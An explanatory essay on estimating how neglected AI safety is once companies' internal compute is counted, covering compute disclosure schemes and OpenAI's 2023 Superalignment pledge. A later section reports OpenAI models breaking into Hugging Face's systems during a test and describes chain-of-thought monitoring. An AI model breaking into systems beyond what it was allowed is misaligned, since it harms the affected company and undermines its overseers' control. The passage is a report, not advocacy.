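# Company computing power for AI safety research as a measure of how neglected the field is

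## Neglectedness and its three inputs of money, people and computing power

Neglectedness means how few resources a problem receives. Donors and people choosing a career use it to judge how much good an extra dollar or worker would do, because the first people to work on a problem usually take the best opportunities and leave harder ones for later. The term comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time help others most. Its members have long regarded AI safety as neglected, since few funders paid for work on making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm and few researchers did it. Counting only money and people leaves out a third input, computing power. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), give computing power to their own safety researchers, and outsiders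 can seldom see how much.

Neglectedness is one of three factors that are multiplied together to estimate the good that one extra dollar or worker does. The fullest statement of this framework is *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Solvability, which most other writers call tractability, is the fraction of the problem that doubling current effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage that the extra dollar or worker adds to what the field already has. For example, a million dollars adds 100 percent to a field that has one million and 0.1 percent to a field that has a billion.

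80,000 Hours credits the framework to the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* illustrates neglectedness with two diseases. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but attracts roughly 100 times as much research money, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. Each tuberculosis death therefore has about a twelfth as much research money behind it. A dollar for tuberculosis research would not necessarily do twelve times as much good, since the remaining work might be harder, which the framework counts under tractability. Coefficient Giving also supports work in crowded fields when the problem is important enough, and over the past decade it has come to put more weight on importance than on neglectedness or tractability.

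### The k/R formula

The usual way to quantify this assumes logarithmic returns. Let R be the total resources going to a field, and suppose that the good the field does equals k ln R, where k is a constant that combines scale and tractability. The marginal value, which is the good done by one more unit of resources, is then k/R. If R doubles, the next unit does half as much good. Every doubling adds the same amount of good, whether it takes the field from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

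Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived nearly the same expression for a different question, the value of research on a single problem of unknown difficulty. One more dollar raises the chance of a solution by k/z, where z is the total invested so far. The value of that dollar is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner. B corresponds to scale, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. In a version where other funders also contribute and their spending grows at a steady rate, annual spending replaces the total invested so far.

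Cotton-Barratt applied the second version to nuclear fusion, using deliberately rough figures: annual spending of $5 billion, a solution worth $1,000 billion a year, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has today. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so k is 1,000 × 0.5 / 4.6, or about $109 billion. Dividing k by the $5 billion in annual spending gives about $22 of expected benefit for each extra dollar.

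The original example can be extended by adding a company that secretly spends another $5 billion a year on its own fusion programme. The true R is then $10 billion. If k is unchanged, the extra dollar is worth about $11, half of what anyone relying on the public figure would estimate.

A tenfold error in R changes the estimate tenfold, as does a tenfold error in the size of the benefit or the chance of success. An error about how much work remains has a smaller effect because the formula uses a logarithm. If success required 1,000 times today's spending instead of 100 times, the logarithm would rise from 4.6 to 6.9 and the estimate would fall by only a third. Cotton-Barratt found this reassuring, since the amount of work remaining is the hardest input to guess, while current spending can, at least in principle, be looked up. For AI safety, however, current spending is difficult to look up.

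In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt explained logarithmic returns by imagining a field with many separate problems. Their difficulties spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, with no strong link between a problem's difficulty and the value of solving it. Researchers solve the easy ones first. Clearing the next tier takes about ten times the resources and yields about the same benefit, because it holds about as many problems, so each doubling of resources produces a similar amount of progress. The pattern holds even if researchers cannot tell which problems are easy. It can fail at the very beginning or end of a field, and it fails where one discovery is worth far more than all the others, which some people would say is the situation in AI safety.

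Returns could also follow other curves. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy thinks of returns to its own grants as logarithmic by default, but that in 2021 it modelled marginal value at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, as falling more slowly, as R to the power of −0.375. Doubling R would then leave the next dollar with 77 percent of its former value, compared with 50 percent under logarithmic returns. Leaving an input out of R would still matter, but less.

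### Why people count money and staff

80,000 Hours defines neglectedness by how many people or dollars are already devoted to a problem. Its scoring table has columns for annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters. More neglected problems score higher. A problem with $100 million a year or 1,000 staff scores 6, and each tenfold increase lowers the score by two points. These columns make sense for donors and people changing careers, who want to know how much money or how many workers a problem already has. Grants and staff lists are also fairly easy to find.

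On these measures AI safety still looks small. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder and committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives mostly to reducing extinction risk from AI, recommended about $34 million that year. Funding is now growing faster, and Coefficient Giving has allocated $1 billion to catastrophic risks of all kinds for 2026. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* put the field's staff at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022, with 600 of the 1,100 in technical work. Those figures give AI safety a score of just under 5 for money in 2025 and just under 6 for staff. When the two scores differ, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one, reasoning that most of the resources must be in that column.

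The staff figure is uncertain. One commenter, who works on technical safety in academia, objected that it counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations and so misses many others. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* refers to a few thousand people working on the most important challenges from AI. Even so, headcount has become the common measure for companies too. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) judged the companies' commitment by headcount and suggested that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

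Measures of money and people both miss a company's internal use of its own chips. If a foundation pays for a university group to rent computing power, the payment is recorded as a grant, but if a frontier developer lets its interpretability team use ten thousand chips for a month, there is no grant or new employee to count. The 2025 staff count lists 40 technical safety workers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and those numbers would be the same however much computing power each person had. A figure for annual spending could include the chips, but only if the company had published how much of its computing bill went to safety. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research (2026)*, for which a contractor to the training programme MATS spent several weeks estimating the headcount and spending of every organisation in the field, relied almost entirely on public information.

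The omission could be large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If, for illustration, one percent of that had gone to safety research, that would have been $160 million, nearly half of Coefficient Giving's commitment for the same year.

80,000 Hours separates direct effort, by people who are consciously trying to solve the problem, from indirect effort, which helps by accident, as general biomedical research helps the study of ageing. It usually scores only direct effort and accounts for the rest by lowering the solvability score. Chips that run an experiment designed to make AI safer are direct effort by any reasonable reading, so they belong in R rather than in the solvability adjustment.

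### What compute is and why research uses it

Compute is computing power from AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, which people need expertise to combine. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images but which also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Developers link thousands of them in data centres.

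Computing power is commonly measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. A thousand chips running nonstop for 30 days use 720,000 GPU-hours. Since a new chip does far more in an hour than an old one, analysts often convert these figures into hours of a standard chip, the Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from about 400,000 a year before.

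AI companies use compute both to train models and to run them. During training, chips pass enormous amounts of data through the network and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. This is the most compute-intensive part of development. After the company deploys the model, each answer to a user takes only a little compute, but a popular product runs many copies of the model at once, so the total is large.

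AI safety researchers need chips because they learn mostly by running experiments. Those without chips often have to wait to test a good idea. To find out whether a new training method makes a model more honest, for example, a team has to train one model with it and another without it, then test both on thousands of questions. The result may not hold for bigger models, so the team repeats the experiment at a larger size, which costs more.

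Discussions of company compute often refer to two branches of safety research, alignment and interpretability. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Its experiments often involve training many versions of a model and checking how each behaves, including in situations where bad behaviour would give it an advantage. Interpretability research studies how the computations inside a trained network produce its outputs. Researchers run the network on large amounts of text, record its internal activity, and often train a second network to sort that activity into patterns a person can recognise.

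### One pool with competing uses

A frontier developer can use the same chips to serve customers, run safety experiments or do capabilities research, which makes models more capable. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and that one person's use of them leaves no less for others. But chips are physical objects, and an hour of chip time used for one job is unavailable for any other.

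Google and Meta each divide their computing power among several uses. Google reports that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes both outside customers and companies paying to use its Gemini models. Google DeepMind shares the other half with internal systems, such as those that recommend content. According to third-party estimates, Meta in mid-2025 used roughly equal shares of its compute for frontier AI and for the recommendation systems behind its feeds and advertisements. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that frontier AI's share has since grown considerably. Managers decide how to divide the compute and can change the shares within months.

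Safety compute has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use the company could have made of the chips. That cost has been rising. By May 2026 the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, and Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both buying as much capacity as they could, as the most likely cause. A company can increase its supply of compute over several years. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold annually in 2024 and 2025, so a safety team with a constant share would have had about four times as much each year without anyone deciding to favour safety. In any given week, though, the supply is fixed, and any extra compute for a safety team has to come from another team. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its secured compute for one line of safety work therefore meant that other teams would have to do without that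 compute.

The k/R formula has a single R, and compute does not add to staff and grants in any obvious way. Under 80,000 Hours' rule of taking the most crowded column, enough company compute would by itself mean that AI safety was no longer neglected. Yet donors cannot redirect those chips, researchers outside the company cannot use them, and the company decides which safety questions they go to. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues for counting the resources behind a particular solution rather than the whole problem. On that approach, the same chips could crowd one line of safety research while leaving another almost empty. This leaves open whether a field with few grants and few staff, but a great deal of company compute, should count as neglected.

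## What counts as compute for safety research

Safety research compute is compute used for research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. The total includes all the GPU-hours of such a project, whether researchers use them to train experimental models, record a network's internal activity or run AI agents that do part of the work. A computing job qualifies if the people who started it mainly wanted to learn how to make AI safer, and if what they learn could apply beyond the model they are studying.

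Most other uses of a developer's chips, such as serving customers and capabilities research, are easy to tell apart from safety research. Idle chips are switched off, broken or waiting as spares.

Safeguards and pre-release tests are closer to safety research, and a company could reasonably describe both as safety spending. Safeguard compute runs protections on models already in use. A common one is a misuse classifier, a model that reads requests and answers and blocks those that, for example, seek help with a weapon. Running the classifier protects people but adds almost nothing to knowledge about safety, whereas the experiments that produced it were research. Companies run pre-release tests to decide whether to sell a new model, so this compute, too, serves a particular product.

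Safeguard compute also grows with sales. If a company's traffic doubles, its classifiers process twice as much, so its safeguard compute roughly doubles even if its researchers get no more chips. Including that compute in R would make safety research look less neglected than it is.

Companies learn something about safety from ordinary business. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its chips among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Gan, an economist, assumed that half of the developer's normal progress on safety needs no dedicated compute because it comes from sources such as studying models already in use, but that fraction is a guess. 80,000 Hours calls this kind of by-product "indirect effort" and usually leaves it out of R.

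### A scheme for logging and publishing compute use

Sorting a whole company's chips in this way takes detailed records, which developers may not keep. Anthropic says in a filing quoted by Gan that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

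In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how a company could keep better records and publish them in a verified compute allocation disclosure, a regular report of how the company divides its compute, checked by an outside auditor. They want to slow AI development by moving compute out of capabilities research, so they care most about distinguishing capabilities research from everything else.

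The company starts by logging every workload in a database, with its GPU-hours, chip type and time. The entry for a research job also records its owner, code and datasets, and links to any agent that launched it and any jobs it launched. An entry for customer use records the model, the amount of text and whether any of that text is used for training. A monitoring entry links to the workload being monitored. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, one research job used 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to run a training script on a collection of web data.

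The company then converts all chips to one unit, such as H100-hours. If it rates a GB200 as equal to 2.5 H100s, the job above would count as 240,000 H100-hours. Conversion can change the shares substantially when teams use different chips. If a safety team has 100 hours on H100s and a capabilities team has 900 hours on GB200s, the safety team appears to have 10 percent of the compute. After conversion at the same rate, it has 100 of 2,350 H100-hours, or about 4 percent.

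Next, AI systems and human reviewers classify each job. Dean and Larsen place under capabilities any work that has a positive effect on capabilities, including work that is useful for both capabilities and safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, and they think the exact line matters little as long as nothing on the non-capabilities side does much to advance capabilities. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle. Dean and Larsen illustrate the outcome with this example:

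| Use | Share of compute | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | Experiments on algorithms and data, production of training data, training of more capable models, and internal use of models for these purposes |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | Research with minimal effect on capabilities |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | Monitors that check for misuse |
| Serving customers | 19% | Use of models through apps, websites and programming interfaces |
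| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | Text from customer use that the company trains on, directly or after paraphrasing it |
| Idle | 7% | Spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet running |

The table has no row for safety research. The closest is non-capabilities research, which gets 4 percent of all compute. That is about 5.9 percent of research compute (4 out of 68), close to Anthropic's estimate for itself. But the row leaves out safety research that also helps capabilities, and it can include research that has little to do with safety, such as work on a narrow product feature. A company with these figures could therefore be using more or less than 4 percent of its compute for safety research.

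Adding the safeguard row to the research row would double the total from 4 to 8 percent. Under the k/R formula, that would halve the estimated value of the next GPU-hour of research, even though researchers would have the same amount of compute.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish these figures about every two weeks. Each report would explain how the company made and checked its estimate, list the chip-conversion ratios and give an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. Dean and Larsen would first include the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires of frontier developers, then move them as soon as possible to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial disclosures.

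The random sample would help estimate neglectedness. Larger projects are more likely to appear in it, so the fraction of sampled projects that concern safety estimates the fraction of non-capabilities compute used for safety. If 18 of the 30 were safety projects, safety research would take about 60 percent of the 4 percent, or 2.4 percent of all compute. The 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly 1.7 to 3.1 percent, and pooling several reports would narrow it.

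In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an auditor would check that the company used the compute the auditor can see in the way it claims, and that it has no compute elsewhere. Lifland regards publication as desirable but not strictly necessary, since an auditor can enforce a limit without it. Outsiders, however, need the published numbers to estimate R.

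Dean and Larsen do not consider the basic version of their scheme robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional audit measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even under that pressure. An error of that size would not hide a large cut in a 64 percent share, but it is a much bigger problem for measuring safety research. If the 6 percent is a share of all compute, it is larger than the entire row for non-capabilities research. The estimate is also provisional. Larsen and Dean (2026) write in the blog version of the proposal that they published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

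### Why one definition errs towards capabilities

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to distinguish capabilities work from other work more carefully. They want a definition under which limiting capabilities compute would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies changed or relabelled their work to get around the limit. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on whether an activity counts as capabilities work.

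The simplest definition that meets these requirements treats everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. Westover and Sheffield make exceptions for activities such as narrow safety work and narrow product development, because they want companies to be able to use the remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. If these activities proved too hard to judge, they would consider counting them as capabilities activities too.

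They do not expect the definition to predict whether a given project will improve capabilities. They much prefer false positives, which count harmless work as capabilities research, to false negatives, which exempt work that speeds up AI progress. This makes sense for a limit, because a false positive takes some compute from a safety team, while a false negative lets the research that the limit was supposed to slow continue and shows other teams how to describe their own projects to escape it.

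However, the preference biases measurements of neglectedness. Suppose a tenth of the 64 percent in Dean and Larsen's example is safety research that also helps capabilities, and that all the non-capabilities research concerns safety. The company then spends 10.4 percent of its compute on safety research, but the published row shows 4 percent. Under k/R, the next GPU-hour is worth less than 40 percent of what a reader would calculate from that row. Safety research would look considerably more neglected than it was, even though every job was correctly classified under the rules.

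IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and, once these pass a threshold, encouraging companies to move resources elsewhere. The compute could go to spreading AI's benefits or to making further automation safer, which for IFP includes strengthening society's resilience as well as improving the models. Resilience work, such as using AI to find and repair weaknesses in hospital software, could prevent a great deal of harm, but it does not make the AI systems themselves safer, so it falls outside safety research compute as defined here.

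### Hard cases

Training from human feedback is the clearest example of a technique that benefits both safety and capabilities. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The developer then trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use this method to make models refuse dangerous requests, and also to make them more helpful and better at following instructions. Epoch AI points out that the quality of the feedback directly affects what capabilities a model gains, and that OpenAI researchers credited reward models, along with a "universal verifier", for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

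Dean and Larsen's rule counts such training as capabilities work. The definition by purpose does the same for a run that prepares a commercial model, since the company mainly wants a better product. An experiment to find out whether human feedback teaches models to flatter their raters is safety research by purpose, but Dean and Larsen's rule might still count it as capabilities work if the results were likely to improve the product.

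Interpretability research is hard to classify because it can improve capabilities after the work is done. A team might trace a model's false statements to a pattern in its internal activity, and a product team might use the discovery months later to make the model more accurate. The purpose of the original work was safety. Dean and Larsen's wording doesn't settle how to count it, because capabilities compute includes work with "any" positive effect on capabilities, while non-capabilities research may have "minimal" effects. Under either reading, whoever classifies the work has to guess at a use nobody has thought of yet. Classifying by purpose avoids this guess, since researchers know their purpose when they start, but a company that wanted to look responsible could exaggerate the safety purpose of its work.

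Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for example, help someone attack a power grid. Dean and Larsen group evaluations with internal inference, the compute a company uses to run models for its own purposes, and count that compute as safety if it does not significantly help capabilities. Most dangerous-capability tests would probably meet that standard. But running the same tests on every new model is pre-release testing. Testing compute counts as safety research only when a company uses it to invent better tests or to learn what the results mean for AI systems in general. If routine testing counted too, companies that release models more often would appear to do more research.

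Compute is also hard to classify when AI agents do the alignment research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and argued that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". When an agent spends a week on an alignment experiment, both the compute that runs the agent and the compute for the experiment should count. The links in Dean and Larsen's log would make it possible to add the two. The compute that trained the agent should not count, because OpenAI built the system to speed up AI research in general. If a possible later use in alignment were enough to reclassify that training, the training of almost any capable model would qualify.

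Agents may also speed up capabilities research sooner than safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback signals and depend more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on about a week's thought and a highly uncertain model. If it is right, a GPU-hour used to run agents will for some time produce less in safety research than in capabilities research, and a safety team with a constant share of compute will fall behind.

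### How far safety work also raises capabilities

Evidence on the size of this effect is mostly indirect. Some comes from post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text, when developers both shape its behaviour and improve its skills. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, an OpenAI model that is probably GPT-4o with further training in reasoning. Epoch AI thinks this further training took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's initial training. The further training and longer reasoning on each question together raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, from 48 to 77 percent. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10 to 71 percent on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. That stage used about a fifth as much compute as the initial training.

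The developers of both models were trying to make them better at reasoning, so the gains don't show how much an average safety experiment contributes. They do show that training on rewards, a technique that alignment researchers also study and refine, can improve a model substantially with little compute. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need very little compute as negligible. This is reasonable for adding up GPU-hours, but less reliable for estimating how much those activities speed up AI. An experiment that improves a reward model could use little compute and still make every later training run more effective.

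Gan's model suggests how much this question matters. In it, a regulator has to fix a company's compute shares before knowing how safety research works, and Gan tried 13 sets of assumptions about that research. In the ten where safety research did not advance capabilities, the chance of catastrophe was within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could have achieved, also using fixed shares, given a modest limit on the services customers could lose. When safety research also advanced capabilities, the gap could reach 5.9 points in Gan's main case. Learning in advance whether safety research advanced capabilities would remove the gap entirely, but learning whether it was unusually unproductive would not reduce it.

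Spillover has this effect because safety research that also advances capabilities delays better models less. Customers therefore lose less, so an informed regulator would choose more safety research. Westover and Sheffield see the same spillover as a way for capabilities to keep advancing despite a limit meant to slow them. Gan assumed the strength of the spillover instead of measuring it, so the 5.9 points indicate the value of knowing more about it but don't estimate how much real safety work raises capabilities.

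A company may also be more willing to fund safety research that improves its products. This research would probably happen without outside support, and it may be common inside companies even while research with no commercial use remains scarce. This is a reason to report safety research that also helps capabilities separately within the total, because excluding it would undercount safety work, while combining it with the rest would make it hard to see which questions receive little compute.

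### Two different figures of 20 percent

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and expanded its monitoring after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test and a new model showed signs of dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* included a plan to monitor more of the company's models' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer or act. It discussed alignment research under a separate heading.

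Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new monitoring covers the company's riskiest work and adds about 20 percent to the compute that work uses. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. A job that needs a million GPU-hours would need about 200,000 more for monitoring, or about a sixth of the total. If the covered jobs made up 10 percent of OpenAI's compute use, monitoring them would add about 2 percent to the company's total.

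Compute used to run the monitors fits the usual definition of safeguard compute, except that some of the monitored models are still in development rather than already in use. The monitors have the same function, which is to catch harmful behaviour as it happens. Research to design better monitors, or to find out whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted, would count as safety research.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then for research on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, over four years. This was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI had secured 100 units by mid-2023, it had promised 20 units, or an average of 5 a year, however large the company later became. The compute needed for monitoring has no fixed total and rises or falls with the amount of risky work. OpenAI could supply all of it without giving its alignment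 researchers any more compute.

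## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent and what its safety team received

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team meant to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised the team compute but did not say how many GPU-hours, so outsiders could not add the amount to R, the total resources going to AI safety. Interpretations of how much compute it promised differ more than seventyfold, and journalists have since reported that the team received 1 or 2 percent of the company's compute.

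### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the promise. In the opening summary, just after introducing the team, Sutskever and Leike wrote that OpenAI was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they promised the same share for "the problem of superintelligence alignment" and added the phrase "over the next four years".

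The words "secured to date" base the pledge on the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, but OpenAI did not explain what it meant by "secured". The company rents its chips from cloud providers, reportedly mostly on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). "Secured" could have meant only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also chips that a provider such as Microsoft had agreed to supply later.

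The size of the pledge could differ severalfold depending on whether "secured" compute includes capacity that was contracted but not yet running. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* lists the company's compute as 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023 and 0.6 in 2024, which Epoch AI treats as year-end figures. If by July 2023 OpenAI had signed contracts for all the compute it was running at the end of 2024, its secured compute was at least three times its working capacity at the time.

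Another ambiguity in "over the next four years" is how long the researchers get to use the chips. Research projects use chip time, so 20 percent of the chips a company has secured can't be converted into a number of GPU-hours without that duration.

The two versions also differ on who would get the compute. One says "this effort", which suggests the new team because the sentence before it is about that team. The other says "the problem of superintelligence alignment", which is broader, and OpenAI added that while the team was its "chief basic research bet", it expected "many teams to contribute". Leike used both descriptions when the podcast host Daniel Filan interviewed him that July, saying the compute was for "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence" (*24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan, 2023).

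Even on the broader version, the compute was for superintelligence safety. OpenAI said the new team's work would add to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. The pledge as written therefore covered more than one team but not all of AI safety. The mention of other teams "scaling them up to deployment" makes the distinction between superintelligence safety and other safety work slightly less clear, since a method first developed for superintelligence might also end up protecting an ordinary product.

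Many people took the pledge to be simpler and larger than it was. Leike himself posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a share of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had yet to buy. A few weeks later, Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, introduced his interview with Leike by telling listeners that OpenAI would give over 20 percent of its computational resources to a project Leike would oversee.

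### Three schedules for the same promise

Over four years, a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023 would give safety researchers as much computing as the full capacity provides in 0.8 years. But OpenAI could also have meant a fifth of a single year's computing, spread over four years. Researchers would then get 5 percent of the capacity each year, which adds up to 0.2 years of the full capacity.

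OpenAI apparently never told the team which interpretation of the pledge it meant. The Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) attributes this to a person familiar with the team's work, who also described a third possibility, in which the team would get 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The table shows how much compute each schedule would provide if OpenAI's capacity grew smoothly and tripled every year, as its power capacity did in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI would then use about 1.8 C-years of compute in the first year, 49 in the fourth and 73 over all four. The last row follows the common impression that OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute.

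| Reading | Total by July 2027 | Share of OpenAI's compute in year one | Share in year four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of C every year | 0.8 C-years | 11% | 0.4% |
| 5 percent of C every year | 0.2 C-years | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 2 percent of C for three years, then 14 percent | 0.2 C-years | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 20 percent of all compute every year | 14.6 C-years | 20% | 20% |

The total in the last row is 18 times that in the first row and 73 times that in the second. Only the first three rows fit the description "secured to date".

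A fixed block of chips equal to 20 percent of C would make up 6.7 percent of OpenAI's capacity after one year of tripling, 2.2 percent after two and 0.7 percent after three. The real decline was probably steeper, because newer chips perform more computation with the same electricity. Epoch AI's estimate of roughly fourfold annual growth in computing power accounts for this, and at that rate the block's share would fall to 0.3 percent after three years.

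Growth also makes the promise of a fixed amount of compute easier to keep. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, giving safety research a steady 1.1 percent of it would be enough to supply 0.8 C-years by July 2027, and a steady 0.3 percent would be enough for 0.2 C-years. In either case, most of the compute would arrive in the last year.

### Why the team needed compute

Superalignment aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that could do alignment research in place of people. OpenAI would then run it on a very large scale to work on aligning superintelligence. The team reasoned that existing methods depend on people judging a model's work, which people will not be able to do for a system much smarter than they are.

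First, though, the team had to make the automated researcher trustworthy, and each part of that plan involved training or running many models. The team would train models using other AI systems to help people evaluate hard tasks. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the models' internal activity. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

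Leike told Filan that he expected to automate research one type of task at a time. For example, an AI system might first write and run experiments, and later suggest which experiments to do next. If it did 99 percent of the tasks, the same staff could produce about 100 times as much research. If it did 99.9 percent, they could produce about 1,000 times as much. He said adding AI researchers would be faster than hiring people because "all you need to do is buy more GPUs". The first automated researcher would help align a more capable successor, which would help align the next one.

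He also thought automation would favour alignment over capabilities research, because alignment had far fewer researchers and the same amount of automated help would make more difference to a smaller group. This holds only if alignment gets its share of the chips. Automated researchers need chips to run, and more chips for their experiments. If a company gave 2 percent of its research compute to alignment and 98 percent to capabilities, it would have far more automated researchers working on capabilities, however few people had worked on alignment before.

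The plan gives some support to the schedule that puts most of the compute in year four, because demand would be greatest once the automated researcher existed and OpenAI could run many copies of it. But the team also needed chips to build the researcher, and according to Kahn, the team was already asking for more than it got within the first year.

### Refused requests and the end of the team

Kahn's article appeared in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him anonymously that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassess every quarter, rather than on a separate block of chips.

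Between budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers could request "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. Kahn's sources said managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn. The team still published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

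Leike described the problem under his own name after resigning that month, posting that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". In the statements Kahn quotes, he did not say how much compute the team had or mention the 20 percent.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five of them said access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, never returned to work, and the sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If the five are right, the team lost compute largely because it lost him. Another source said the shortage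 went back to the team's first days, which would mean OpenAI had probably never fitted the pledge into its compute budget.

Kahn's sources did not say how much compute the team actually received. If it received 5 percent of C, it was far short of 20 percent but on schedule if OpenAI had meant 5 percent a year. If OpenAI had meant to deliver most of the compute in year four, the large allocation would not have begun until July 2026. The reports of refused requests are still evidence against a generous reading, since a company that planned to deliver later could have told the team its plan.

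Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team. It told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was moving them elsewhere in the company, and described this as folding them into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, viewed the change more favourably than most commentators, though he granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

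Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by outlining a different approach, which Kahn understood to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future models safe. Much of that work would be pre-release testing, so the same number of GPU-hours would support less safety research.

### OpenAI's reply to five senators

Two months later, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman in a letter (US Senate, 2024) whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was devoting. Their question left out the pledge's words "secured to date" and referred to AI safety research in general rather than superintelligence alignment.

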